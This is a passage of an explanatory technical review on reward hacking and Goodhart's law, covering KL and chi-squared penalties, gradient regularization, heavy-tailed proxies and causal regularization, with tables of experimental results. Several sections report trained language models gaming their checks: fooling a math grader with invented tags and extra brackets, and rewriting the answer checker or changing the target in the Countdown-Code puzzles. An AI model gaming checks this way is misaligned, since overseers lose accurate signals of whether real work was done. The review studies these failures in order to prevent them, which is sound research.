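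Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation, while theirs compares occupancy, the share of time each policy spends in each situation taking each action. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly when the effects of actions build up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline's actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

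The experiments covered five environments. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes. Without restraint, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely. The chatbot test used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. A larger reward model was used as a stand-in for the goal. The table gives the median score on the goal over five runs, and higher is better. Where Laidlaw and colleagues tried two versions of an occupancy penalty, the table shows the better one.

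| Environment | Baseline | No restraint | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

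In every test, unrestrained optimization did worse than the baseline and the right kind of restraint did better. Measuring occupancy seems to have mattered more than the choice between chi-squared and KL divergence. Chi-squared was clearly better only in the tomato-watering robot test, and KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation. In the chatbot test, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the spread across the KL runs.

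The share of the possible improvement that restraint achieved also varied. Training directly on the goal scored −0.93 in traffic and −43.4 in glucose control, and the best restrained policies achieved about 85% of the gain from direct training in both. In the pandemic simulation, direct training scored −2.65, and restraint achieved only about a fifth of the gain. All the restrained results somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use the penalty strength that scored best on the goal, which someone with only the proxy couldn't identify.

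The theorem excludes policies that go places the baseline never goes, so it guarantees nothing about them. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed environments in which a better policy exists but the lower bound never rises above zero. A system that maximizes the bound will at worst stay at the baseline, avoiding harm without improving on it.

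Anyone using the theorem also has to estimate r, which is difficult when hacks are rare. If people judge 50 baseline answers in the three-output example, there is a 36% chance that none of them is the hack. The sample then contains only outputs 1 and 2, so the correlation looks perfect and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

### Reward models and the amount of data

The best-known evidence for language models comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which gold scores rose and then fell. Their KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, which widened the gap between the two.

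Larger language models started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores still peaked at about the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This result is plausible under the covariance condition if the flaw is mainly in the reward model, whose errors stay the same whichever language model is optimized against it.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how much extra training data helps a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They consider a language model whose possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true reward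 can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term reflects how far the system may move, and the other term reflects what it can learn from the data. The system can identify good answers only among those included in some comparison, and the best of roughly 2pM relevant answers is only about σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above average. Moving further than about log(pM) nats therefore has no guaranteed benefit. Since best-of-n sampling moves a system by roughly log n nats, this suggests sampling no more candidates than there are comparisons relevant to the prompt.

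Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score was roughly linear in the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992. A linear fit in log M did almost as well, at 0.990, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger reward models. Reweighting the answers exponentially, as an ideal KL penalty would, gave the same pattern.

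Either way, adding data extends the safe range slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The theory covers only estimation error. Its ideal proxy is the expected reward given the comparisons. That proxy is calibrated, so as optimization increases, the expected true reward levels off but never falls. A fall like the one in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a proxy that is systematically wrong, as in Gans's example, where the weight on the spurious feature would remain however many comparisons people made.

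### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

A KL penalty keeps a system near its baseline because that is where someone checked the proxy. But the proxy may also be accurate in some places far from the baseline, and a system that could find them would have less need to stay close. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards such places. Their idea is that hacks often sit on sharp peaks in the proxy score, where a small change to an answer, such as a few odd formatting tags, causes a large jump.

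The method, gradient regularization, maximizes the proxy score minus a multiple of the squared length of its gradient. The gradient measures how quickly the score changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, so the penalty steers training toward regions where the score changes slowly. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes it again and compares the two. In one set of mathematics experiments, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

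The argument linking flatness to accuracy has three steps. Penalizing the gradient leads training to parameters where small changes hardly affect the proxy score. If the policy adds normally distributed noise of fixed size to an average action, and the proxy is smooth, small changes in the action hardly affect the score there either. Finally, if the true reward can't change faster than a fixed rate L, any faster change in the proxy between two similar actions must be an error.

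To make the last step precise, let P be the probability that the policy produces a pair of actions at most δ apart whose proxy scores differ by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. The proxy's excess loss (how much worse it predicts human preferences than the true reward would) is then at least 2·(s(K) − s(Lδ))²·P, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Sharp peaks therefore guarantee errors, but a proxy can also be wrong where it is flat.

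Ackermann and colleagues first studied reference resets, an existing technique that keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the baseline with the current policy. They used it to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as judge. Between resets, the gradient jumped and then shrank, and as it shrank, so did the reward model's errors on the policy's current answers. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three models also improved, but the fourth fell from 82.5% to 82.0%.

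That result is hard to explain with the covariance condition. If training found the exact optimum each time, k rounds with a penalty β would multiply the baseline by exp(λU) k times, which is the same as one round with a penalty of β/k, so resets would amount to less restraint. In the experiments, resets and a weaker fixed penalty did reach similar proxy scores, but resets gave much higher gold scores. Gradually weakening the penalty also helped, but less. So two runs with similar proxy scores can differ greatly on the goal, and the formula for the ideal optimum misses this difference because the result of real training depends on the path it takes.

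They then compared gradient regularization with the alternatives. In the general-instruction tests, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
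| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization performed best at every size. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization still performed best with the weaker reward models, but resets performed best with the strongest, by 42.4% to 40.2%.

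The hacking was more obvious in a test on school mathematics problems. A small language model graded the answers, and although it was given the correct solutions, the model being trained learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented tags. The trained model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, solved 37.5% of the test problems before training and only 1.9% after unrestrained training. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization.

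When a simple program checked the answers instead, leaving less to exploit, the KL penalty lowered the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularization raised it to 56.2%. The KL penalty lowered accuracy because it kept the model close to a weak baseline, which solved only 3% of the problems. The comparison is a little unfair to the KL penalty, though, because Ackermann and colleagues carried its strength over from earlier experiments without tuning it for mathematics. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularization for these tests either, but they found that it benefited from a higher learning rate.

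These results are promising, but the models are small and the theory fits them loosely. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language models choose among discrete words. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the correct answer may lie at a sharp peak.

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method may favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong, although they saw no such case. Gans's example shows how one could arise. Suppose the system has one adjustable parameter per output and gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The gradient for an output is its probability times its proxy score minus the average score. All three gradients shrink to zero as the system approaches always producing the hack, just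 as they do when it approaches always producing the best answer. The penalty vanishes in both cases, and the hack still has the higher proxy score.

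## When does staying close to a baseline fail to protect?

A KL penalty rests on the idea that a system can't go far wrong if it stays close to a trusted baseline. That idea fails when the proxy gives a few rare outputs enormous scores, because making them slightly more common adds almost no KL divergence. It also fails when the baseline already produces hacks, because staying close to it preserves them.

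### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Suppose the baseline produces a certain hack once in a million outputs. A flaw in the proxy gives the hack a score of 1,000, while ordinary outputs score around 0. If a new policy produces the hack 1% of the time and scales everything else down by the same factor, its KL divergence from the baseline is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

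Picking the better of two outputs produces a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the baseline. A change less than half that size can raise the average proxy score by about 10 while barely affecting how well the outputs meet the goal, since 99% of them are as good as before.

Rarer and more extreme hacks require even less divergence from the baseline. If the baseline produces a hack worth a million points once in a trillion outputs, raising that rate to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

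Whether hacks can keep raising the proxy score while staying this close to the baseline depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, which means the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Both hacks above fit a heavy tail in which a score of at least x has probability 1/x². If that probability were e^(−x), a score of 1,000 would be so rare that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 9.9 nats, and the million-point version would require about 10.

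*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this formally. If the baseline's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any proxy score and any KL budget above zero, some policy within that budget has a higher average score. The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)), where P(U > t) is the baseline's probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, this bound shrinks to zero as t grows. If the goal is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly raise its average. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the goal ends up no better than under the baseline. The paper calls this loss of all benefit from optimization "catastrophic Goodhart". The goal can also fall below the baseline if the hacks do enough harm, but the term doesn't require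 that.

Adjusting the KL penalty's coefficient, β, doesn't solve the problem. With a truly heavy-tailed proxy, the constant Z_λ in the reweighting formula is infinite for every λ above zero, so no best policy exists. Real systems have finitely many outputs, so a best policy exists, but it may be a bad one. For example, if the scores of ordinary outputs are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at β = 50 points per nat produces the 1,000-point hack 99.8% of the time. At β = 100, the hack's share falls to 2.2%, but the penalty is so strong that ordinary outputs improve by only 0.01 points on average.

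Training may never find these policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that with a fixed weight on the KL penalty, the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still let the goal improve. It suggests a worse outcome for the common practice of adjusting the weight to hold KL divergence near a target. Once a system reaches that target, it can still raise its score by making its hacks more extreme, offsetting the added divergence by giving up improvements in its ordinary answers.

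A bounded proxy prevents this failure. If nothing can score above 10, producing the hack 1% of the time adds only 0.1 to the average. But capping scores can introduce its own error. Profits from stock trading really are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Quantilization and chi-squared penalties are less prone to this failure because they limit large increases in a rare output's probability more tightly than a KL penalty does. But strict selection can also fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the baseline average as the threshold rises.

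### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but random strings are a poor stand-in for a real baseline.

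Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the experimenters also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method designed to find attacks on language models. The best input scored about 2.6 points above the average, but its probability under the baseline language model was about e^(−1340). Using it 1% of the time would move a system 13.35 nats from the baseline and raise the average score by only about 0.026. A system could pick exclusively from the top 1 in 600,000 of the baseline's outputs without moving any further.

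The search found no way to hack these two models while staying close to the baseline, but it could have missed one among more than 10^2000 possible inputs. When error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty lets the goal grow without limit. This result conflicts with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score rose and then fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the independence assumption fails, because the features that produce large errors may also make answers worse.

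Even mild dependence between the proxy's error and the goal value can stop the average goal value from growing as selection gets stricter. Suppose goal values are normal with variance 1. The proxy adds normal noise with variance 4 for options worth between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The error averages zero at every goal value and has a light tail. But very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy options, none of which is worth more than 1, so stricter selection can't push the average goal value far beyond 1.

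### When the goal has a tail too

Heavy-tailed error matters less if the goal has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the effect of keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

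When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, meaning that its density falls as a power of its size, selection takes the strong form. The average goal value rises, peaks and then falls back to where it started. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a large value x tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to x. Bad options need bigger errors than good ones to pass the threshold, so those that pass overshoot it by more, and a higher score among the options that pass is a sign of a worse option.

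For this kind of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting roughly the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from an approximation for very small errors, so it is unreliable at 0.9. It would also be far too cautious for normally distributed noise, where selection never starts to do harm.

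Staying close to a baseline can also be too cautious when the error is heavy-tailed. If the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. In one example where both followed power laws and the error had the heavier tail, the harm began only when selection was stricter than about one in four million.

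These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, the average goal value can fall without limit. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every goal value, but its tail is slightly heavier at lower goal values, so the worst options get the most extreme scores. Checking the proxy's average accuracy at each goal value would not reveal this danger.

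*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*, a follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), examines two cases where goal and error are dependent. In one, they are jointly normal, and the goal keeps rising whenever its variance is larger than the error's. The larger variance guarantees a positive covariance between proxy and goal, so the result agrees with the covariance condition. The correlation among the top options still falls to zero, but Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the goal keeps improving.

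In the other case, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly when the goal value is low. As the selection threshold m rises, the average goal value falls towards its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is the power at which the error's density falls. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal value to a quarter if b is 3 and to a sixteenth if b is 5. A lighter tail (a larger b) does more damage here because a large error is then possible only if the goal value is extremely low. The example is artificial, but it shows that judging whether optimization is safe requires knowing which options the large errors favour as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

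### A baseline that only imitates the trusted behaviour

The cases so far have involved a trustworthy baseline and a flawed proxy. But a language model's baseline is usually an imitation of human writing, so it only approximates the behaviour that people trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a small KL divergence from the imitation doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the human writing it imitates.

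Suppose a careful person would never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate that person takes it once in a million times. Raising the action's probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.082 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person. Even a good imitator gives such actions some probability in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rule out that the person would act strangely there. In the formal model of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, preventing a system from reaching nearly the maximum reward requires a fairly tight KL limit, which can be loosened only extremely slowly as the imitator gets more training data.

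### A baseline that already contains hacks

When hacks are already common in the baseline, the optimizer doesn't need to find a rare output. Dividing the reweighting formula for one output by the same formula for another gives a ratio that He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse image generators:

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((U(a) − U(b))/β).

If a is a hack, b is a correct answer, and both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1. The ratio of hacks to correct answers then stays the same as in the baseline, whatever the value of β.

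For example, suppose a coding model solves a problem 30% of the time, produces a hack that passes the tests 30% of the time, and fails the tests 40% of the time. Answers that pass earn a reward of 1, and answers that fail earn 0. As before, λ is 1/β, so the restraint gets weaker further down the table.

| λ | Correct | Hacks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
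| 2 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.4% |

Hacks rise towards 50%, while the KL divergence never exceeds 0.51 nats. If hacks are useless but harmless, training is still worthwhile, because correct answers rise too. If a hack does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the effects cancel at every level of restraint. If it does more harm, even the gentlest training makes the outcome worse. Searching fewer candidates doesn't change the ratio of hacks to correct answers either, if the system breaks ties at random.

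The result depends on the rewards being equal. If the hack earns just 0.02 more than a correct answer, its odds relative to the correct answer rise 7.4-fold at λ = 100. *Rate or Fate* (2026), which models training with unreliable automatic checks, finds that any positive KL penalty prevents bad answers from taking over completely, but that their final share can approach 100% as the penalty weakens.

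GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, is meant to address the opposite problem, that good images the baseline rarely produces will stay rare. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy score looks suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also periodically resets the baseline to the current policy. The researchers trained an image generator on two tasks, writing legible text in a picture and following instructions about objects and their positions. The quality score in the table comes from a separate model of human preferences that was not used in training.

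| Method | Text: proxy | Text: quality | Objects: proxy | Objects: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the loss of quality but slowed learning. It probably worked because the baseline rarely produced the noisy, blurred images that the proxy scored too highly. GARDO learned as fast as unrestrained training and avoided most of the damage, although on the second task its images scored lower than the untrained model's. Its advantage comes partly from the extra information in the two other reward models, which help identify the hacks. If those models scored the hacks as highly as the proxy did, GARDO would have no basis for singling them out.

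### When training amplifies the hacks

The preserved ratio describes the ideal optimum, and real training can do worse. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a puzzle in which they had to combine some numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The models also had access to the program that checked the answer, so they could either solve the puzzle or cheat by rewriting the checker or changing the target. When eight models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

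They then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. Every solution had passed the checker, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. After this step, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to peaks of 80–90% in two of them, and one of these cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated after the same training.

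The ratio formula can account for some of this rise, because it applies to each puzzle separately. If a model solves a puzzle 0.01% of the time and cheats on it 1% of the time, cheating already makes up 99% of the accepted answers. But the formula can't explain why correct solutions became rarer in the two worst models, since at the optimum every accepted answer is at least as likely as it was in the baseline. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment shows how training can amplify hacks from an earlier stage, but they report no KL setting, so it doesn't test whether a KL penalty would have prevented the amplification.

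Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem can make it more likely on others. Every problem therefore reinforces a trick that works everywhere, but if a trick works on only one problem, training on the others makes it less likely. They tested this with a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers at the start. After training with plain gradient descent, the share was 5% when few problems had the same accepted wrong answer and 100% when they all did. With Adam, another common training method, the share in the latter case averaged only 16% and varied widely between runs.

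In the same experiments, when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without a KL penalty nearly eliminated hacks and reached 98% accuracy. A strong penalty brought hacks back to their baseline share and lowered accuracy to 82%.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), by contrast, training didn't amplify the hacks. Zhang trained small coding models for 400 steps, without a KL penalty, on tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that failed a stronger set of tests stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Li and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how widely a hack works. Each of Zhang's flawed test suites accepted different wrong programs, while rewriting the checker works on every puzzle. They haven't tested this explanation on full-size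 language models.

Removing cheating from the baseline worked much better. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheating examples before the imitation step, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition.

Changing the proxy to deduct points for detected hacks can also help. By the ratio formula, a deduction of p points multiplies the odds of a hack relative to a correct answer by exp(−p/β), so a stronger KL penalty (larger β) weakens the deduction's effect. In the example that starts with equal shares of hacks and correct answers, a deduction of 0.25 cuts hacks to 8% of accepted answers at λ = 10, but only to 38% at λ = 2. In the puzzle experiments, deductions of 0.25 to 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, and larger deductions worked better. Cheating was easy to detect there because it always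 involved an unauthorized change to a file.

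## Does restraint help when the proxy does not cause the goal?

In the cases so far, the optimizer chose among outputs that each had a fixed quality. In a causal failure, someone changes the proxy itself. If the proxy has no effect on the goal, restraint can't create one, but it can sometimes correct an exaggerated estimate of a real effect.

### Selecting and intervening

A basketball club that recruits taller players gets better ones on average, but it gains nothing by giving its current players high heels. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the result of recruiting depends on E[V | U = u], the average goal among cases where the proxy happens to equal u. The result of handing out heels depends on E[V | do(U = u)], the average goal after someone sets the proxy to u.

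Mateusz draws the difference as a diagram in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. In the diagram, an action should change the target, which should then change the measure. If the action reaches the measure by another route, the measure can improve without the target improving. Alzheimer's research may offer an example. Researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques in the brain help cause the disease, so they developed drugs against the plaques. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them won't necessarily help patients.

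When the proxy has no effect on the goal, optimizing the proxy doesn't improve the goal, however strong the optimization. Neither one-inch nor two-inch heels improve skill, though one-inch heels probably cause fewer twisted ankles. Restraint saves effort and reduces side effects, but it is best not to optimize the proxy at all.

Restraint can do more when the proxy has a real effect that people overestimate. Suppose players who spend an extra hour a week in the gym are one point better, but the gym causes only 0.4 of that point and their motivation causes the rest. Tiredness from x extra hours lowers performance by x²/2 points. A coach who thinks the gym causes the whole point will prescribe one hour, for a net loss of 0.1 points. Prescribing half an hour gives a net gain of 0.075 points.

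Best-of-n sampling, quantilization and the ideal KL-penalized policy only select among outputs the baseline can already produce. Each multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy score, so outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities. If a system picks the longest of ten answers, that answer will on average be as good as baseline answers of that length. Padding a short answer changes its quality only by what the padding adds. Real training can teach a network to pad, because it adjusts the network's parameters rather than just choosing from a fixed list.

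### When confounding behaves like noise

In the gym example, motivation is a confounder because it causes both the proxy and the goal. Confounding is normally a misspecification error, because data on a thousand more players would contain the same misleading pattern. Penalties on coefficients usually do little to correct such errors, but *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) describes an important exception.

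Suppose a player's score depends linearly on several measured habits, with true effects θ, plus a remainder E. Ordinary regression without a penalty returns

θ + Σ_XX⁻¹·Σ_XE,

where Σ_XX contains the covariances among the habits and Σ_XE their covariances with the remainder. The second term is the error. In a small sample it arises because habits and remainder correlate by chance. With unlimited data it remains only if hidden causes affect both.

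Janzing considers many independent hidden causes that each influence the habits and the score with randomly drawn weights. He compares this case with a small sample that has no hidden causes. He proves that if there are as many hidden causes as observations in the sample, and the weights follow the same distributions as the sample's data and noise, then the true effects and all the covariances have the same joint distribution in both cases. Estimating the effects from unlimited data with fifty hidden causes is therefore the same problem as estimating them from fifty noisy observations with no hidden causes. Ridge regression and lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of coefficients instead of their squares, use only these covariances, so they work equally well in both cases.

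Ridge helps because this kind of confounding, like noise, distorts the estimate most in directions where the data vary least, and ridge shrinks the estimate most in those directions. A penalty of α keeps s/(s + α) of the estimate along a direction with variance s. If the true effects and the confounding are both normally distributed, the best α is the variance of the confounding divided by the variance of the effects. Unlike a penalty against noise, this one should not be reduced as data accumulate.

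The result depends on there being many hidden causes, with random weights unrelated to the true effects. Suppose instead that a single hidden cause, good coaching, raises the score and all of thirty habits, and that each habit also has an independent part with the same variance as coaching. All the confounding is then in the direction where the habits rise together, which has an s of 31. Differences between habits have an s of 1. A ridge penalty of 1 keeps 97% of the confounding but only half of any true differences between the habits' effects, so it makes the estimates less informative about which habit to change.

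Janzing asks readers not to quote the result "without also mentioning the strong assumptions". He also warns against using it to justify blindly inferring causes from heavily penalized regressions.

### Setting the penalty without an experiment

Statisticians often choose a penalty by cross-validation. They fit the rule to part of the data with several penalties and keep the penalty whose rule best predicts the rest. Janzing calls this pointless for estimating causal effects, because the same hidden causes affect the held-out data. A rule that relies on the confounding predicts those data well, and with unlimited data cross-validation would choose no penalty. A useful test would need data from settings where the hidden causes act differently.

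He therefore estimates how strong the confounding is. Under his assumptions, confounding tilts the estimated coefficient vector towards directions in which the habits vary little, so he can work out from the vector's direction roughly what share of its squared length is error. If that share is 60%, he raises the penalty until the squared length falls to 40% of its original value.

Janzing tested this on simulated data with 30 predictors, 1,000 observations and random confounding. He counted a success when the penalized estimate was clearly closer to the true effects than both the raw estimate and a guess of zero for every effect. He counted a failure when the penalized estimate was clearly farther from the true effects than at least one of those two.

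| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, estimated confounding | 69% | 8% |
| Ridge, cross-validation | 8% | 56% |
| Lasso, estimated confounding | 55% | 13% |
| Lasso, cross-validation | 15% | 54% |

The simulation draws its confounding at random, as the theory requires, so real data are a harder test. One real dataset came from an optical device in which a random light disturbed both a nine-pixel image and a sensor measuring the screen's brightness. Of twelve cases, three had no room to improve, three improved substantially, and none got worse.

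The other test on real data used tasters' ratings of red wine and 11 measured ingredients. Janzing treated the regression on all 11 as the truth, then dropped alcohol to create confounding among the rest. His method cut the relative error from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso. Assuming that no ingredient matters gives an error of 0.5, so ridge did only slightly better than that.

### Two estimates that shrinkage treats differently

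Suppose two habits have true effects of (1, 0), but confounding makes them look like (1, 1). Multiplying both estimates by c gives a squared error of

(1 − c)² + c².

The error falls from 1 with no shrinkage to 0.5 at c = 1/2, and no value of c brings it to zero. The shrunken estimates are still equal, so shrinkage doesn't help a coach who can change only one habit decide which to change. Janzing's rule of matching the true length would set c to 0.71 here, giving an error of 0.59.

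If a habit's true effect is 1 but its estimated effect is 0.5, any shrinkage increases the error, and the right correction is to double the estimate. Such cases are common where people act on their own knowledge of what works. For example, if coaches assign extra training to their weakest players, many of the players who train most will be weak, and training will look less useful than it is.

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out which of these situations calls for which penalty. Let g be the error that confounding adds, so that the estimate with unlimited data is θ + g. They define the confounding strength as

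ζ = ⟨g, θ + g⟩ / |θ + g|²,

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching coefficients. The factor that minimizes the squared error is c = 1 − ζ. The first example has ζ = 1/2 and the second ζ = −1, which gives the factors of 1/2 and 2 found above. If all the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, ridge multiplies every coefficient by 1/(1 + α), so the best penalty with ample data is α = ζ/(1 − ζ) when ζ lies between 0 and 1.

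With limited data, the penalty also has to deal with noise. Vankadara and colleagues analysed this case for large numbers of predictors and observations, and compared the best penalty for causal effects with the best one for prediction:

- If ζ is positive, the causal penalty is always the larger of the two, and it grows with ζ.
- If ζ is 1 or more, the best causal penalty is infinite, so the best ridge estimate is zero for every effect.
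- If ζ is negative, the causal penalty is the smaller one, and it can be zero or even negative.

A negative penalty enlarges the coefficients. In the model, a penalty of zero or less is best when −ζ times the signal-to-noise ratio is at least γ·max(1, γ)/(1 − γ)², where γ is the number of predictors per observation. With ζ = −1 and a signal as strong as the noise, a positive penalty helps only when there are fewer than about 2.6 observations per predictor. With more observations, noise matters less than confounding, which a positive penalty makes worse.

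Janzing conjectured that causal estimates generally need stronger penalties than predictions do. Vankadara and colleagues confirmed this for cases where the true effects and the confounding arise independently. Two unrelated vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, which puts ζ between 0 and 1. The coaches who assign training to weak players violate the independence condition, because they create the confounding in response to an effect they already expect.

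Observational data alone can't show which case applies, because any confounded model of this kind produces the same data as some unconfounded one. Janzing estimates ζ by assuming that the confounding is random, but his method also needs the predictors to vary less in some directions than in others. The simple formula for α assumes that they vary equally in all directions, so his method can't estimate ζ in the case where the best penalty is easiest to calculate.

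### Spurious features in reward models

Reward models learn from comparisons in which the better answer may also tend to be longer, more polite or more flattering. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call such features spurious if they correlate with people's preferences in training but don't make an answer better. They mainly analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but also cover ordinary reward models.

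Their formula is easiest to follow with one quality feature and one spurious feature, length, each scaled so that the squared difference between two answers averages 1. Let m_Q and m_L be the average amounts by which preferred answers exceed rejected ones in quality and length, and let r be the correlation between the two differences. While the differences in learned scores are small, the weight on length is

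2·(m_L − r·m_Q) / (β·(1 − r²)),

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Length can gain weight because preferred answers are longer on average, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, or because length correlates with quality, which they call leakage.

They prove that the weight on spurious features is almost never zero when either condition holds, even with unlimited data. The exception is an exact cancellation, which for a spurious feature such as length means that preferred answers are longer by exactly the amount their quality explains. This happens whenever judges respond only to quality, their errors follow the standard logistic model, and the system can measure quality as well as the judges can. In practice, judges may like length for its own sake, and length may be much easier for a network to measure than quality.

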